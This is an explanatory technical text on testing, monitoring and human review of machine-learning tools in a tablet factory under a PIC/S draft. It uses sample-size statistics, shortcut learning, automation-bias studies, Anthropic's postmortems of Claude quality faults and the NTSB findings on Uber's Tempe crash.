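PIC/S asks for a test set, and subgroups, large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", but gives no figure or formula. The usual calculation is short. If the network misses a share *p* of defective tablets, it catches any one of them with probability 1 − *p*, and it catches *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The factory wants a test that a network with an unacceptable miss rate would pass at most 5% of the time, so it sets that probability to 0.05 and solves for *n*:

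$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a miss rate of 1%, this gives −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299. If the network catches all 299, the factory can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. This means that a network with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty, not that this network has a 95% chance of being good enough. Only defective tablets count towards the 299, however many good ones are tested.

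The last column of the next table gives the chance that the factory's own network, with its true miss rate of 2%, would pass.

| Claim about the miss rate | Defective tablets needed, with none missed | Chance that the factory's network passes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 30% |
| Below 2% | 149 | 5% |
| Below 1% | 299 | 0.2% |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | Practically none |

In the first row the claim is true, but the network would still fail the test seven times out of ten, because a single miss is enough to fail. A firm can reduce this risk by testing more tablets and allowing some misses. For instance, 473 defective tablets with at most one miss support the claim "below 1%" as strongly as 299 with none. If the network misses 20 of 1,000 defective tablets, its measured miss rate is 2%, but the factory can only claim a rate below about 2.9%.

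The draft requires an approved test plan that sets the criteria, including the number of misses allowed, before testing begins. Any departure from the plan has to be investigated and justified. Without these rules, a team could keep adding tablets to the test until the model passed.

Each subgroup needs its own sample. Six kinds of defect in two tablet strengths make twelve subgroups, so at 299 tablets each the test needs 3,588. Common defects are easy to collect, but at ten cracked coatings a day the factory would need a month's production to find 299 of them. It could crack coatings by hand, but would then have to show that the cracks look like those the machines make. It could also use a smaller sample for that subgroup and report a weaker claim.

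The formula also assumes that each tablet is a separate piece of evidence. If one jammed punch cracked all 299 tablets in an afternoon, the cracks may be nearly identical and provide little more evidence than one would.

The factory also can't take its defective test tablets from the network's own reject bin, although 490 of them land there every day. The bin holds only defects that the network catches, so the network would score 100%. Someone has to find defects another way, by searching through tablets of which only one in 200 is defective.

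### Test tablets that the developers haven't seen

A network with 4 million weights can do well on its training pictures by storing their quirks, so the test has to use pictures that played no part in building it. PIC/S requires a firm that splits its test data off from a larger collection to do so before training starts, and the developers must never have had access to the test data. The firm must also log who opens the data and keep no copies elsewhere. PIC/S also says that staff who have seen the test data should not train the same model. If a firm is too small to keep them apart from the training, they may work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen the data.

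All photographs of the same physical object also need to stay together, in either the training set or the test set. If a technician photographs each defective tablet twenty times and a program then splits the photographs at random, most tablets will appear in both sets. The network could then label a test photograph correctly just by recognising a particular chip from training.

PIC/S also wants a record of how many times the firm has used the test data. Suppose the engineers train twenty versions of the network, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and try each one on the 299-tablet test. If the versions' errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version misses nothing. The engineers would install that version and report a clean result, though its true miss rate would still be 1%.

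A few wrong labels can also spoil a test of this size. If 1% of the tablets labelled defective are actually good, a set of 299 contains about three good ones, and a network that correctly classifies them as good will fail the test. The draft therefore calls for very accurate labelling, for example through independent checks by several experts or through laboratory tests.

### An "undecided" result

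So far the factory has rejected every tablet that scores above 0.5 and passed the rest. PIC/S suggests that a model might flag an outcome as "undecided" when its confidence is very low, instead of making an unreliable prediction. The factory could pass tablets that score below 0.2, reject those above 0.8, and send the rest to a person.

Suppose 1,000 tablets a day fall in the middle, including six of the ten defects that the network used to pass. At five seconds each, a person can check them in under an hour and a half. If she catches all six, the daily misses drop from ten to four.

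The other four score below 0.2, so no band in the middle will catch them. The clean tablet that scored 0.83 because of a dim lamp also falls outside the band. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, Christian Debes, who heads data analytics and AI at the firm SPRYFOX, says a responsible team treats a confident wrong answer as a serious incident and checks whether similar inputs fail too. In his experience, most teams log the case, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on, because the model is right 98% of the time and they have features to deliver.

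The score is also easy to misread as a probability. Suppose the engineers trained the network on equal numbers of good and defective tablets, and that in a set of pictures with the same balance, 90% of those scoring 0.9 show defective tablets. A score of 0.9 then multiplies the odds of a defect by nine. On the line those odds start at 1 to 199, so they rise to 9 to 199, or about a 4% chance of a defect. The factory should therefore set its limits from results on the line's own mix of tablets.

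### Shortcuts that pass the test

A network can pass a large, independent, well-labelled test for a bad reason. Suppose the factory's inspectors had few defective tablets, so they collected them in a tray for months and then photographed them together in the laboratory, where the light is slightly yellower than on the line. They photographed all the good tablets on the line. The network can then tell good tablets from defective ones just by detecting yellow light. The held-back pictures were taken in the same two places, so this works on them too, and the network scores close to 100%. On the line, where no picture is yellow, it passes every defective tablet.

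A pattern like this, which predicts the right answer in the data but isn't what the task is about, is called a *shortcut*. Collecting more pictures in the same way only gives the model more evidence that the yellow light predicts the right answer.

The deviation classifier that Bhandari's client built had this fault because it depended on words such as "sterile". It would probably have done well in a test on new reports from the site it was trained on. Scoring the packaging site's reports separately would have exposed the problem before anyone relied on the tool.

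Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues looked for it in models that learn what normal items look like and flag anything different. Factories often use such models because defects are rare and varied. The effect was widespread and came less from the data than from the models' structure, which kept them from picking up the relevant features however much data they had. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of model so that their weaknesses cancel out.

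Reviewing which parts of a picture influenced the verdict can help. The draft requires such a review, though the reliability of the methods is disputed. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) describes a detector tested on a standard set of industrial photographs. Its F1 score was above 0.9, higher than expected, for five kinds of object, including pills and capsules. Heat maps showed that it relied largely on the pixels showing the defect.

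A map like that would rule out the yellow light, but it shows only where the important pixels are. If a network relied on how sharp a crack's edge looked, the map would still highlight the crack, and the network would start missing cracks when the lens slipped out of focus.

### Networks that tie on the test

Suppose the factory trains two networks from different random starting weights. In the test pictures, every cracked coating has a dark line across it and a little loose powder beside it. The first network relies on the line and the second on the powder. Each misses 20 of 1,000 defective test tablets. Then the factory fits a suction nozzle that removes loose powder. The first network performs as before, but the second starts passing cracked tablets.

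Machine-learning researchers call this *underspecification*, meaning that the data and the test don't determine which of several rules the network learns. It differs from the yellow light in that a good network was available but scored no better, so the factory couldn't have used the results to choose between the two. Stein and Raidl collect experiments showing that changing the starting weights alone can produce a different network.

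The danger is that conditions change, as they often do in factories. Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* that models trained on data from one machine, production line or factory often perform poorly on another.

The factory can look for the problem by comparing the networks' results tablet by tablet. If both miss the same 20 tablets, they may be using similar rules. If each misses a different 20, their results differ on 40 tablets despite their equal scores, and those 40 are worth examining. The factory can also dim a lamp, turn the tablets or wipe off the powder, and see which network stays accurate.

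PIC/S encourages this by asking for test data that cover all the common and rare variations in the intended use. But a firm can test only the variations that somebody thought of. Few people would have thought to list "no loose powder" before the nozzle arrived.

### Changes after installation

Test results remain valid only while the test conditions hold. The draft puts the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control, so the firm must document each change and decide whether to retest the model. This includes changes to the physical objects in front of the camera, so a new coating supplier counts, and a change to the nozzle would too. A firm that decides against retesting must fully justify that decision. Bhandari's client tightened its own rules in the same way and now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the classifier at a site where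 it wasn't trained.

Other changes are unplanned, such as lamps dimming, lenses collecting dust and machines wearing. *Drift* is a change in the inputs or the process after a model has been tested. PIC/S asks firms to watch for it by monitoring both the inputs and the model's performance.

Inputs and scores are easy to monitor because nobody needs to know which tablets are defective. A program can record the average brightness of the pictures every hour, or the share of tablets with scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The factory would quickly notice a dimming lamp, but it still wouldn't know whether the network had started to miss more defects, and a new kind of crack might leave these figures unchanged.

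Performance is harder to monitor, because nobody knows about the defects the network misses. Suppose its miss rate rises from 2% to 10%, letting through 50 defective tablets a day instead of ten. Daily rejects fall by 40, from 1,485 to 1,445. That number typically varies by about 39 by chance, so the drop would take about a week to stand out. Even then, it would look the same as if the machines were making fewer defective tablets.

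The factory could instead have a person inspect 200 passed tablets a day, picked at random. Of the 98,555 passed tablets, 50 are now defective, so the daily sample would contain an average of 200 × 50 / 98,555, or about 0.1, defective tablets. The audit would take about ten days on average to find the first one, by which time roughly 500 defective tablets would have left the line. There is a 5% chance that it would find none in 30 days. Finding one would also be weak evidence that the miss rate had risen, since the same audit would find one about every seven weeks at the old rate.

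Feeding the network known defects works far better. With 50 a day, the expected number of misses rises from one to five. If an alarm sounded whenever the network missed four or more in a day, the old miss rate would set it off by chance about once in eight weeks. At the new rate, the alarm would have a 75% chance of sounding on the first day and a 94% chance by the second.

| Daily check | Expected finds at a 2% miss rate | Expected finds at 10% | Time to notice |
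|---|---|---|---|
| Person inspects 200 passed tablets | 0.02 | 0.1 | About ten days for the first find |
| Factory feeds in 50 known defects | 1 | 5 | One or two days |

The network will pass some of the known defective tablets, and the factory has to retrieve them before they reach a bottle, for instance by running the set while the normal flow is stopped. Handling also wears tablets down, so a chip may grow and become easier to detect, which makes the network look better than it is. The set also contains only kinds of defect that somebody has already seen. Only the random audit could turn up a new kind, but it is slow, so the factory has a reason to keep both checks.

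### How Anthropic's tests missed a month of faults

Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale, and their models' outputs are harder to mark right or wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one case in unusual detail. In early August 2025, some users of the company's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic found it hard to tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. It found three separate faults in the software and equipment that run the models.

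The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, went to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were badly affected while others noticed nothing.

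The second fault began on 25 August. A wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to words that rarely belonged in the answer, and some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Others got code with obvious errors.

The third involved how the software picks each next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one of the most likely. Parts of this calculation ran at different numerical precisions, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic had put in a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code, believed they had removed the cause, and took the workaround out. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most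 likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

Anthropic corrected the second fault on 2 September, after eight days. It released a repair for the first on 4 September, after 30 days, but the repair did not reach every platform until 18 September. It withdrew the third change from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September. Also on 12 September, it announced on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) that it had identified the causes.

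Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations throughout, and it released changes to small groups of users first. It says its evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The scores were also noisy. Suppose a model working correctly solves 800 of an evaluation's 1,000 tasks. If 0.8% of the tasks go to the wrong server and all fail, the score drops by about six tasks, while a fresh sample of 1,000 tasks would move it by about 13 in either direction. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

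This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't check its statement that it never lowers quality to cope with demand. But the company admits enough mistakes to make the account useful. It attributes the trouble entirely to the software and equipment around the models. In a case like this, a factory that checked every morning that its network's weights were unchanged would have found nothing wrong, which is a good reason for the draft to put the whole system under change control. Anthropic said it would build more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems its customers use.

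### Similar failures since

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another wave of complaints, within a year of the previous one, to three changes in its products. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long waits made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had produced slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

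On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, and Claude kept working while losing track of why it had chosen its actions. Code reviews by people and by software, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

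After weeks of testing had shown no harm, Anthropic added an instruction on 16 April for the model to keep its answers short. Engineers later removed the instructions line by line and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Fortune (2026) reported that by then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's remedies included having more of its staff use the exact public version, which applies the rule about representative test data to the people doing the testing.

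An investigation can also end without a main cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent, though neither its product figures nor its own use had shown a problem. A group of engineers spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one by one. They found no single large fault, but they did find some older hardware that performed slightly worse, a bug that made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, and a loss of quality each time the program summarised a long conversation to make room for more. They also noticed that users were connecting more tools to Codex, so part of the decline may have come from changes in what people asked it to do.

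The tablet factory buys the language model behind its report-drafting agent, so it depends on a supplier that may learn of a fault from its customers. The factory's engineers could apply the method of known defects here too, by keeping 40 old deviations whose causes they have established, running them through the agent every week exactly as staff use it, and counting the drafts that leave out the real fault.

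## Having a person check the model

From testing, the factory knows how often its network errs, but not which of today's tablets it has got wrong. Many firms therefore have a person approve or overrule the model's outputs. The process may wait until somebody approves the next step (a *human in the loop*), or keep running while somebody watches and can step in (a *human on the loop*). Wood and Rebera point out that neither arrangement guarantees that the person can intervene when it matters, since in high-frequency trading, for example, nobody is fast enough.

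A reviewer needs evidence about the case that doesn't come from the model. Without it, she can judge only whether the output looks plausible. She also needs time to examine that evidence and the authority to overrule the model. She has to find out afterwards whether she was right, because otherwise she can't learn when to trust the model.

### The operator at the reject tray

Suppose one operator reviews all 1,485 rejected tablets in an eight-hour shift and may release any she judges to be good. She has about 19 seconds for each. Her evidence is good because she can turn the tablet itself under a working lamp. About two in three of the rejections are false alarms.

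The ten defective tablets that the network passes each day never reach her tray. She can only save good tablets from being discarded, and she may release defective ones by mistake. If she releases 5% of the 490 defective tablets in the tray, the number of defective tablets leaving the line rises from ten a day to about 35. Her work reduces waste at some risk to patients, so a manager who lists it as a protection for patients is mistaken.

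The tablets she releases go into bottles with the rest, so she also never learns which of them were defective unless somebody rechecks a sample. After a month of mostly false alarms, she may start to expect the next tablet to be good before she looks at it.

The factory's other reviewers have different weaknesses:

| Reviewer | Evidence apart from the model's output | Time | Authority | Feedback |
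|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator at the reject tray | The tablet | About 19 seconds | Can release a tablet | None without a recheck |
| Engineer approving the agent's reports | Machine logs and the people on shift, if he consults them | Depends on the queue | Can rewrite the report | Weeks later, if the fault returns |
| Manager using the worker scores | What she has seen of the worker | Usually enough | Doubtful, if pay follows the score | Almost none |

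The engineer has to find the evidence himself, and he has little reason to when the draft is well written. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people looked for visual defects in video games. AI assistance raised their accuracy overall, but accuracy fell significantly when the AI described a picture wrongly. Giving the testers detailed knowledge of their own partly reduced this drop.

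### Radiologists and tools they couldn't question

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how professionals deal with opaque tools in daily work. Over ten months they spent more than 500 hours observing radiologists at a large US teaching hospital and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. The study covered 40 radiologists in three departments. The first department looked for lung cancer, the second looked for breast cancer, and the third estimated children's bone age, a measure of how mature the skeleton is.

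Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists in departments that each had a neural-network tool. The tools had good published results but gave no reasons for their outputs. The radiologists formed their own judgement before clicking to see the tool's output. In most of the cases observed, the output differed from their judgement, and they became less certain.

The lung radiologists responded by going back to the CT scan, which shows the chest in many thin slices. When the tool marked a spot they had not, they zoomed in on it, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared the scan with earlier ones. One radiologist found three marks he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Lebovitz and colleagues call such work *interrogation practices*. Although the tool could not answer questions, the radiologists could still examine the patient's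 images in more detail.

The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending under three minutes on each case. Their tool often marked tissue they had already judged harmless, and they usually dismissed the marks after a quick look. When the tool marked nothing, they were no more willing to drop a suspicion.

The bone-age radiologists had one X-ray of a hand and a textbook with a standard image for each year of age. Their tool gave ages in years and months, a finer scale than the textbook's. In one case, a radiologist put a child's bone age between eight and nine, while the tool's estimate was close to ten. She checked the X-ray and the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

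Only the lung department regularly used its tool's results, although attitudes to AI were similar across the departments and all three tools were about equally opaque. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons: the tool helped with something the lung radiologists felt unsure about, they were under less severe time pressure than the breast radiologists, and their images gave them more to examine. Three departments are too few to determine how much each reason mattered.

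It also can't show that the lung department made better diagnoses. The hospital had no full record of what later happened to patients, so the radiologists lacked feedback too. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of an area that the tool had not marked, and a week later a colleague judged the area benign. The tool may have been right, but nobody could know without following the patient for longer.

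Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when experts don't relate the tool's results to their own knowledge, the arrangement is much closer to automation than to collaboration. A reviewer who accepts every result fits that description. The breast radiologists mostly ignored their tool, so they worked almost as if they didn't have it but still lost time to it.

### When reviewers accept wrong outputs

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility.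 Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the very experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI product, and they were wrong far more often than the factory's network, which misjudges about one tablet in a hundred. The percentages therefore don't carry over to the factory, but they are a good reason not to assume that a skilled person will notice an error.

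A reviewer may also stop gathering evidence. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot arm with a camera that helps to inspect kitchen-appliance panels at the Silverline factory. The system cut the time for each check from 82 seconds to 61. Eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the component 82% fewer times, which the paper describes as a lighter visual workload. This is a benefit if the robot does the inspecting, but if the firm also relies on operators to catch the robot's mistakes, they have much less evidence to work with. Several operators reported feeling less engaged and were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI.

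### Heat maps in a factory and in a clinic

One way to help a reviewer is to show her where to look. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this with *heat maps*, which colour the parts of a picture that matter most to a model's score. They ran the first of two experiments in 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The final sample of 48 workers had an average of 13.8 years' experience. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defective boards.

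Every worker saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen half also saw a heat map of the suspected defect. The second experiment, in 2024, used the same design with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions.

In the results below, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective items correctly rejected and the share of good items correctly approved. For the radiologists, an X-ray with a lesion counts as defective.

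| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the circuit boards. Workers who saw only its score did worse, so a firm that added them as a safeguard would have had more errors. Workers with heat maps did slightly better than the AI and took no longer over each picture.

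The heat maps also raised the radiologists' accuracy, but only because the radiologists followed more of the model's correct outputs. They overruled fewer of the wrong ones. One possible reason they differed from the workers is that a missing component is easy to confirm once it is pointed out, whereas a faint shadow on a lung can remain doubtful however long a radiologist looks at it. The workers also had a picture of a faultless board beside them for comparison.

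There is less evidence about wrong outputs than the table suggests. The AI's published error rates imply that it was wrong on only five pictures in each experiment, missing two defects or lesions and raising three false alarms. The workers' improvement from 86.4% to 96.9% is therefore about half a picture per worker. Senoner and colleagues also acknowledge in the preprint that 14% of the pictures showed defects or lesions, more than the participants would normally see. They argue that this hardly matters because both groups saw the same pictures. That keeps the comparison between the groups fair, but it doesn't show how well anyone would check the tablets the network passes, of which about one in 10,000 is defective.

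### Later experiments on explanations

Later experiments have been less encouraging about whether explanations help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI model gave them advice that was right for 75% of the listings. Participants who also saw a written explanation followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without an explanation. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

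Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. They followed more of the correct advice but overruled only 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% among participants who did not see these separate assessments. The extra information changed behaviour only when the two assessments agreed. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Those who saw both the separate assessments and the explanations made the right decision 66.9% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all of the AI's advice.

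Whether an explanation helps people catch a model's mistakes may depend on its form and on their experience with AI. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people checked factual claims with an AI's help. Those who saw explanations that identified the relevant evidence and how it supported the AI's verdict accepted wrong advice no more often than those who saw no explanation. The paper suggests that such explanations may make flawed arguments easier to spot, but warns that cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations misled people without AI experience into trusting a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with AI experience.

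*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed AI explanations. Heat maps and similar methods tended to improve clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effect on decisions and on automation bias was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar examples or named medical concepts were associated with both better opinions and better performance.

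A heat map can also mislead a careful reader. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) finds that papers on factory inspection mostly show maps that highlight "the right region" without testing whether the pixels there drove the model's prediction. The operator at the reject tray should use a map as a hint about where to look and then judge the tablet itself.

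### Whether a person is worth adding

Wood and Rebera make the strongest general argument for keeping people involved. They argue that people can bear moral responsibility, and that a person of good judgement can respond to features of a situation that nobody could have written into a rule. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) gives some practical support for this. It studied experts who used AI to mark arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, in patients' recordings, and concludes that people cope better than AI with cases unlike the training data and that AI helps most as a quality-control step. But experts using the AI typically didn't identify individual events better than the AI did alone, and some relied on it too much.

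Reviews of the research can seem to contradict each other because they make different comparisons. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people alone with people using AI reported positive results. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Both findings can be true, because an AI tool can improve a doctor's work even if the doctor makes the tool's results worse. A firm that wants a person to catch the model's errors needs the second comparison, because it already has the model.

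*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should build medical AI so that practitioners can understand how it reached a recommendation and engage with it critically. That would help, though the lung radiologists engaged critically with an opaque tool by using other evidence. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar instead propose clearly separating the work of AI from that of radiologists.

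Separate roles would suit the tablet line. The operator would decide about rejected tablets, where she has good evidence, and nobody would claim that a person was checking the 98,515 that pass. The factory would still rely on known defects and the random audit to notice a rise in the network's misses.

### Testing the reviewer

A firm can start by measuring the overrule rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the firm Make says that people who approve 99% of an AI's proposals are probably rubber-stamping them. Janet Bastiman of Napier AI calls an overrule rate near zero a red flag.

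How often a person should overrule the model depends on how often it is wrong. An operator who made no mistakes would overrule 67% of the network's verdicts at the reject tray, while an equally accurate inspector of passed tablets would overrule only 0.01%, so her low rate would not be a sign of carelessness. But if one in ten of the agent's reports names the wrong cause and the engineer approves 99% of all the reports, at least nine in ten of the bad ones are getting through.

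An overrule rate in the right range doesn't prove that the review is sound, either. An operator who released two tablets in three without looking would have an almost perfect rate but send out about 330 defective tablets a day.

Tracking reviewers can also change what they do. In the experiment behind *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers gained less from an AI's recommendations when others could see how much they relied on the AI. The AI was 85% accurate on its own. Among workers who would otherwise have beaten that figure with its help, this visibility kept one in four from doing so. The factory would do better to use overrule rates to find faults in the process than to rank its operators.

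Planted errors give more direct evidence. A supervisor could add defective tablets to the reject tray, with marks visible only under a special lamp, and count how many the operator releases. If she releases none of 59 planted tablets, the calculation used for the network supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that she releases fewer than 5% of such defects. She should know that the factory runs these tests, but not when. Some should come at the end of a shift, when she is tired. To test the engineer, the supervisor could write a report that gives the wrong cause for an old deviation whose cause is established. If the engineer approves the report, the supervisor would withdraw it before it enters the records.

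The factory can also ask reviewers to decide before they see the model's output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then looking at changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. Suppose the engineer names the right cause in 150 of 200 deviations by himself and in 160 after reading the agent's reports. The gain of ten could come from correcting 14 mistakes and making four new ones, or from correcting 40 and making 30. The second case would suggest that he often follows the agent whether it is right or wrong.

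An operator at the reject tray already knows that the network rejected every tablet there. To let her decide first, the factory could give her a daily batch of rejected and passed tablets mixed together and compare her verdicts with the network's afterwards. Deciding first doesn't guarantee that people will use the model well, since staff in all three hospital departments did so and only one department regularly used the results.

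Planted errors won't work for the tool that scores workers, because nobody knows the correct score. The manager can still write down her own assessment before she looks at the tool's. If she switches to the tool's score nearly every time the two differ, she isn't checking it, even if the factory requires her signature on every score.

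## Finding the cause when a predictive model fails

The factory can use known defects and planted errors to detect that its inspection network has started to fail, but not to find out why. To find the cause, engineers have to reconstruct what happened to particular tablets, often days later, from whatever the line recorded at the time.

### What to record

Engineers depend on records far more with a trained model than with a hand-written rule. For each tablet, the factory should keep the following, with times from one shared clock:

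| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The picture as the camera delivered it | Whether the trouble was already in the picture |
| The preprocessing: cropping, scaling and any other changes before the picture reaches the network | Whether the network received what the camera took |
| The version of the weights | Which network produced the score |
| The limit for rejection | Whether somebody had moved it |
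| The score and the verdict | Whether the error was narrow or confident |
| What the machine did with the tablet | Whether the right tablet went into the bin |
| Any override, with the person's name and reason | Whether a person changed the outcome |

This network's score doubles as its measure of confidence. If a model reports its confidence separately, the factory should keep that figure too.

The network's verdict and the machine's action need separate log entries because they can differ. If the air jet that removes rejected tablets fires a few milliseconds late, it hits the next tablet instead. The network's verdict was right, but the jet has discarded a good tablet and let a defective one continue to bottling.

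At one byte per pixel, each picture takes up 40,000 bytes, so a day's pictures take up 4 gigabytes and a year's about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. If a firm with larger pictures kept only the rejects to save space, it would have no pictures of passed tablets to compare them with, or to search if a patient returned a cracked tablet from that batch three months later.

### What the records showed in Tempe

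On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and Uber gave it the data from the whole trip and a playback of what the sensors had picked up.

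These records ruled out several simple explanations. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, the system reported no sensor failure during the trip, and Uber's other Volvos of the same model were running the same system. The investigators could also list, to a tenth of a second, how the software had labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
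|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (an unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
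| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Much of what followed from those labels is as traceable as Knight Capital's losses. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but a written rule discarded those positions whenever the label changed. With almost every new label, the software therefore treated a walking woman as stationary. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. By then the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and in that situation it was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked back at the road about a second before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before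 the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Engineers could find and rewrite each of these rules, and Uber did. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and it brakes hard in an emergency even if braking can only reduce the force of the crash.

The timeline doesn't show why the label kept changing. The labels came from software that combined laser, radar and camera data, and NTSB notes that developing such systems relies on machine learning. Its final report says the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the system wasn't designed to account for jaywalkers. This explains the wrong predicted path better than the wrong label, since the same report says the software could identify pedestrians, and could predict that one would cross mid-block as long as the label "pedestrian" held. The missing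 crosswalk also doesn't explain why the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" in about a second. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical document behind the timeline, lists the switches but doesn't explain them.

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to Uber, the new version would have labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. The replay is useful, but the new version contained many changes at once. Those the NTSB describes mostly concern path prediction and braking, so they don't show what was wrong with the old labelling.

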